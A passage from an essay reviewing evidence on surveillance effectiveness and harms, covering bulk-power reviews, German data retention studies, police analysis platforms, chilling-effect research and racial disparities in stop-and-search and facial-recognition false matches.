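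In Britain, David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, reached a much more favourable conclusion. While Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Act, the government asked him whether the agencies needed the bulk powers in it. He and a small security-cleared team studied some sixty cases, questioned agency staff and read internal papers. In the *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), he found a proven operational case for bulk interception, bulk communications data and bulk personal datasets, and a distinct but not yet proven case for hacking equipment in bulk. Other methods could sometimes have done the same job, but he thought they would often have been slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

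The agencies supplied the cases and had a strong incentive to choose favorable ones, and nobody compared them with similar investigations that lacked the data. Anderson also had no mandate to judge whether the results justified the intrusion. A power can be useful and still disproportionate, as the German court found with Hesse's software.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. The American board asked whether one programme had changed the outcome of investigations, and weighed that against the programme's harm to privacy. Anderson asked whether a wider set of powers helped the agencies in work including cyber defence and operations abroad. His cases suggest that bulk data are most useful for finding the unknown phone or contacts of a known person whom the agency has reason to look for.

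Germany came closer to an experiment because phone companies stored everyone's traffic data from 2008 until a Federal Constitutional Court ruling ended the practice in March 2010. The Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg then studied whether losing the data had left a gap in protection, on behalf of the federal justice authorities. Its researchers compared clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police consider solved, over more than twenty years, interviewed practitioners, and looked at neighbouring countries. In a report completed in 2011, they found no sign that clearance rates had fallen after the storage ended. Switzerland had kept such data for years without solving noticeably more crimes.

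Investigators told the same researchers about cases that had collapsed for lack of data, and the Federal Criminal Police Office counted thousands of requests that companies could no longer answer. This is consistent with an unchanged national rate, because the data mattered in too few cases to move it. The researchers had only a short period to study and acknowledged that their statistics were too coarse to settle the matter, but they could rule out a large general effect. Anyone who wants such data back therefore has to argue from particular offences, above all those committed entirely online.

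### What police platforms have achieved

GFF told the federal interior ministry in April 2026 that there was no evidence that automated analysis or biometric searches of the internet make police work more effective. GFF is a litigant in these disputes, but the police have responded with individual cases rather than an evaluation.

Hesse's police point to gangs that blow up cash machines, whose cars, phones and earlier arrests are recorded in many separate files. Bavaria's police have mentioned the September 2024 shooting near the Israeli consulate in Munich, after which they used their platform to look into the gunman. These uses are plausible, but officers already had a crime and sometimes a name, and wanted to find connections quickly. The cases therefore support searching for links from a suspect, but provide little evidence about searches meant to identify one.

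The arrest of Daniela Klette, which the detectives' union cites in favour of face searches, is even weaker evidence. A journalist working on a podcast had found pictures of her with face-search tools, but the police said a tip from the public led them to her.

Even a good example of a successful search doesn't show how often searches succeed. Hesse's police were opening about 14,000 searches a year in 2022. A dozen successes could mean that the platform is indispensable or that it almost never matters, depending on what the other searches produced and whether an ordinary query would have done as well. An evaluator could find out with fairly little work by drawing a few hundred searches at random from the logs and checking how many produced a lead that officers used, how long finding it would have taken without the software, and what happened to the people who turned out to be irrelevant.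 Baden-Württemberg must publish the number of its analyses, which is a start, but that number alone isn't enough to answer these questions.

Researchers have evaluated simpler forecasting tools. Dominik Gerstner of the Max Planck Institute studied a trial of burglary forecasts in Baden-Württemberg in the winter of 2015 to 2016. He found that any reduction in burglary was probably moderate and hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. The state later stopped using the software. In Chicago, the police listed the 426 people a program rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood reported in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had presented the list as a way to protect people, but officers may have used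 it mainly as a list of suspects.

### Do people change their behaviour?

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people who feel watched hold back from lawful activities. The effect is hard to measure because someone who decides not to read an article or join a march leaves no record of that decision.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After newspapers published the first Snowden documents in June 2013, views fell by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not drop in the same way.

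His data record what people did, which most studies of the subject can't offer. But interest in terrorism follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have sent readers to these articles shortly before the disclosures, and some of the fall could be their interest fading. Page counts also don't show who stopped reading, or whether they read the same things somewhere else. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches across many countries and found a smaller decline in searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. A decline in two different sources makes coincidence less likely, though both studies depend on the same event.

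In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reports an experiment with 255 participants, some of whom read a reminder that the National Security Agency monitors online activity. All then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State and said whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder mainly affected people who thought the surveillance was justified and believed that most others disagreed with them about the strikes, making them less willing to speak. So people who accept surveillance may be the ones who adapt to it, in which case public approval doesn't show that it does no harm. However, the sample was small, the study covered only one topic, and participants only said what they would do.

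The same problem is worse in surveys. In 2008, opponents of data retention commissioned a poll of about 1,000 Germans. Half said the new law would keep them from contacting a drug counsellor, a therapist or a marriage counsellor by phone or email, and 11 per cent said they had already held back at least once. People who have just been asked about surveillance tend to overstate how much it bothers them.

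Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) studied a much harsher case: the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which recruited far more informers in some districts than in others. They compared counties on either side of district borders. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other less, voted less and earned less, even many years after reunification. The study's design is one of the best in the field, but a state that imprisons critics differs from one whose software discards a witness statement in a fraction of a second. The study shows that surveillance can do large and lasting harm, but not at what level of surveillance the harm begins.

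None of these studies concerns a police database. The closest is *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), in which the American sociologist Sarah Brayne analysed two large surveys. People whom the police had stopped, arrested or locked up were less likely than comparable people to use hospitals, banks, schools and regular jobs, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which mostly don't keep records. Brayne could not rule out other differences between the groups, but general distrust of institutions would not easily explain why involvement was lower only where records are kept. If the same is true in Germany, the Humanistische Union's fear that witnesses will stop reporting crimes is reasonable, and it would apply most to districts where the police already stop many people. Nobody seems to have measured whether crime reports fell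 in Hesse after 2017.

### Who gets the false hits

The burden of being searched falls unevenly under both kinds of power. For suspicion-based and other searches combined, the Home Office found that officers in England and Wales searched Black people at 3.8 times the rate of white people, or 4.9 times if it filled gaps in the records with officers' impressions of ethnicity. Arrest rates were similar, at 16.7 per cent for Black people and 14.5 per cent for white people.

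Similar arrest rates do not prove that officers apply the same standard to everyone, because an average can hide many weak searches behind a few strong ones, and officers themselves decide whether to arrest. Some readers do take the rates as proof, reasoning that officers would find less if they searched Black people on weaker grounds. Even if the standard were the same, these figures mean that a Black person was still nearly five times as likely as a white person to go through a search that ended without an arrest.

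Removing the suspicion requirement has not made the burden more equal. *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*, by the campaign group StopWatch, counts 504 section 60 searches of Black people and 107 of white people in London in the year to March 2025. Adjusted for census population, Black people were searched at about nineteen times the rate of white people. Officers found nothing on 79 per cent of the Black people and 75 per cent of the white people. StopWatch warns that the numbers are small and that officers often leave ethnicity out of the record. Some of the gap arises because section 60 orders cover places where violence has happened, many of which have a larger share of Black residents than London as a whole. The rest must come from officers' choices, since the power lets them pick anyone and they can't search everybody. Harcourt and Meares wanted to avoid this combination of searching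 without suspicion and having no rule for choosing whom to search.

German police don't publish comparable figures. In a 2023 analysis of about 15,000 interviews, the Expert Council on Integration and Migration, an advisory body, found that 8.3 per cent of people who thought others saw them as foreign said police had checked them in the previous year, compared with 4.4 per cent of everyone else. The survey did not separate checks with a reason from those without, and it relied on people's memories.

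Software can remove the officer's choice but introduce a different inequality. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police use to compare a suspect's picture with millions of custody photographs. It searched for people who were not in the database, so every match was wrong. At a low match threshold, the program suggested a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people, including 9.9 per cent of Black women. The calculation for rare targets used one error rate for everyone, but in this test searches for Black women produced false matches about 250 times as often as searches for white people.

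Police chiefs responded by raising the minimum score for a match, which removed much of the difference. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent, and within about a month the chiefs restored the old minimum.
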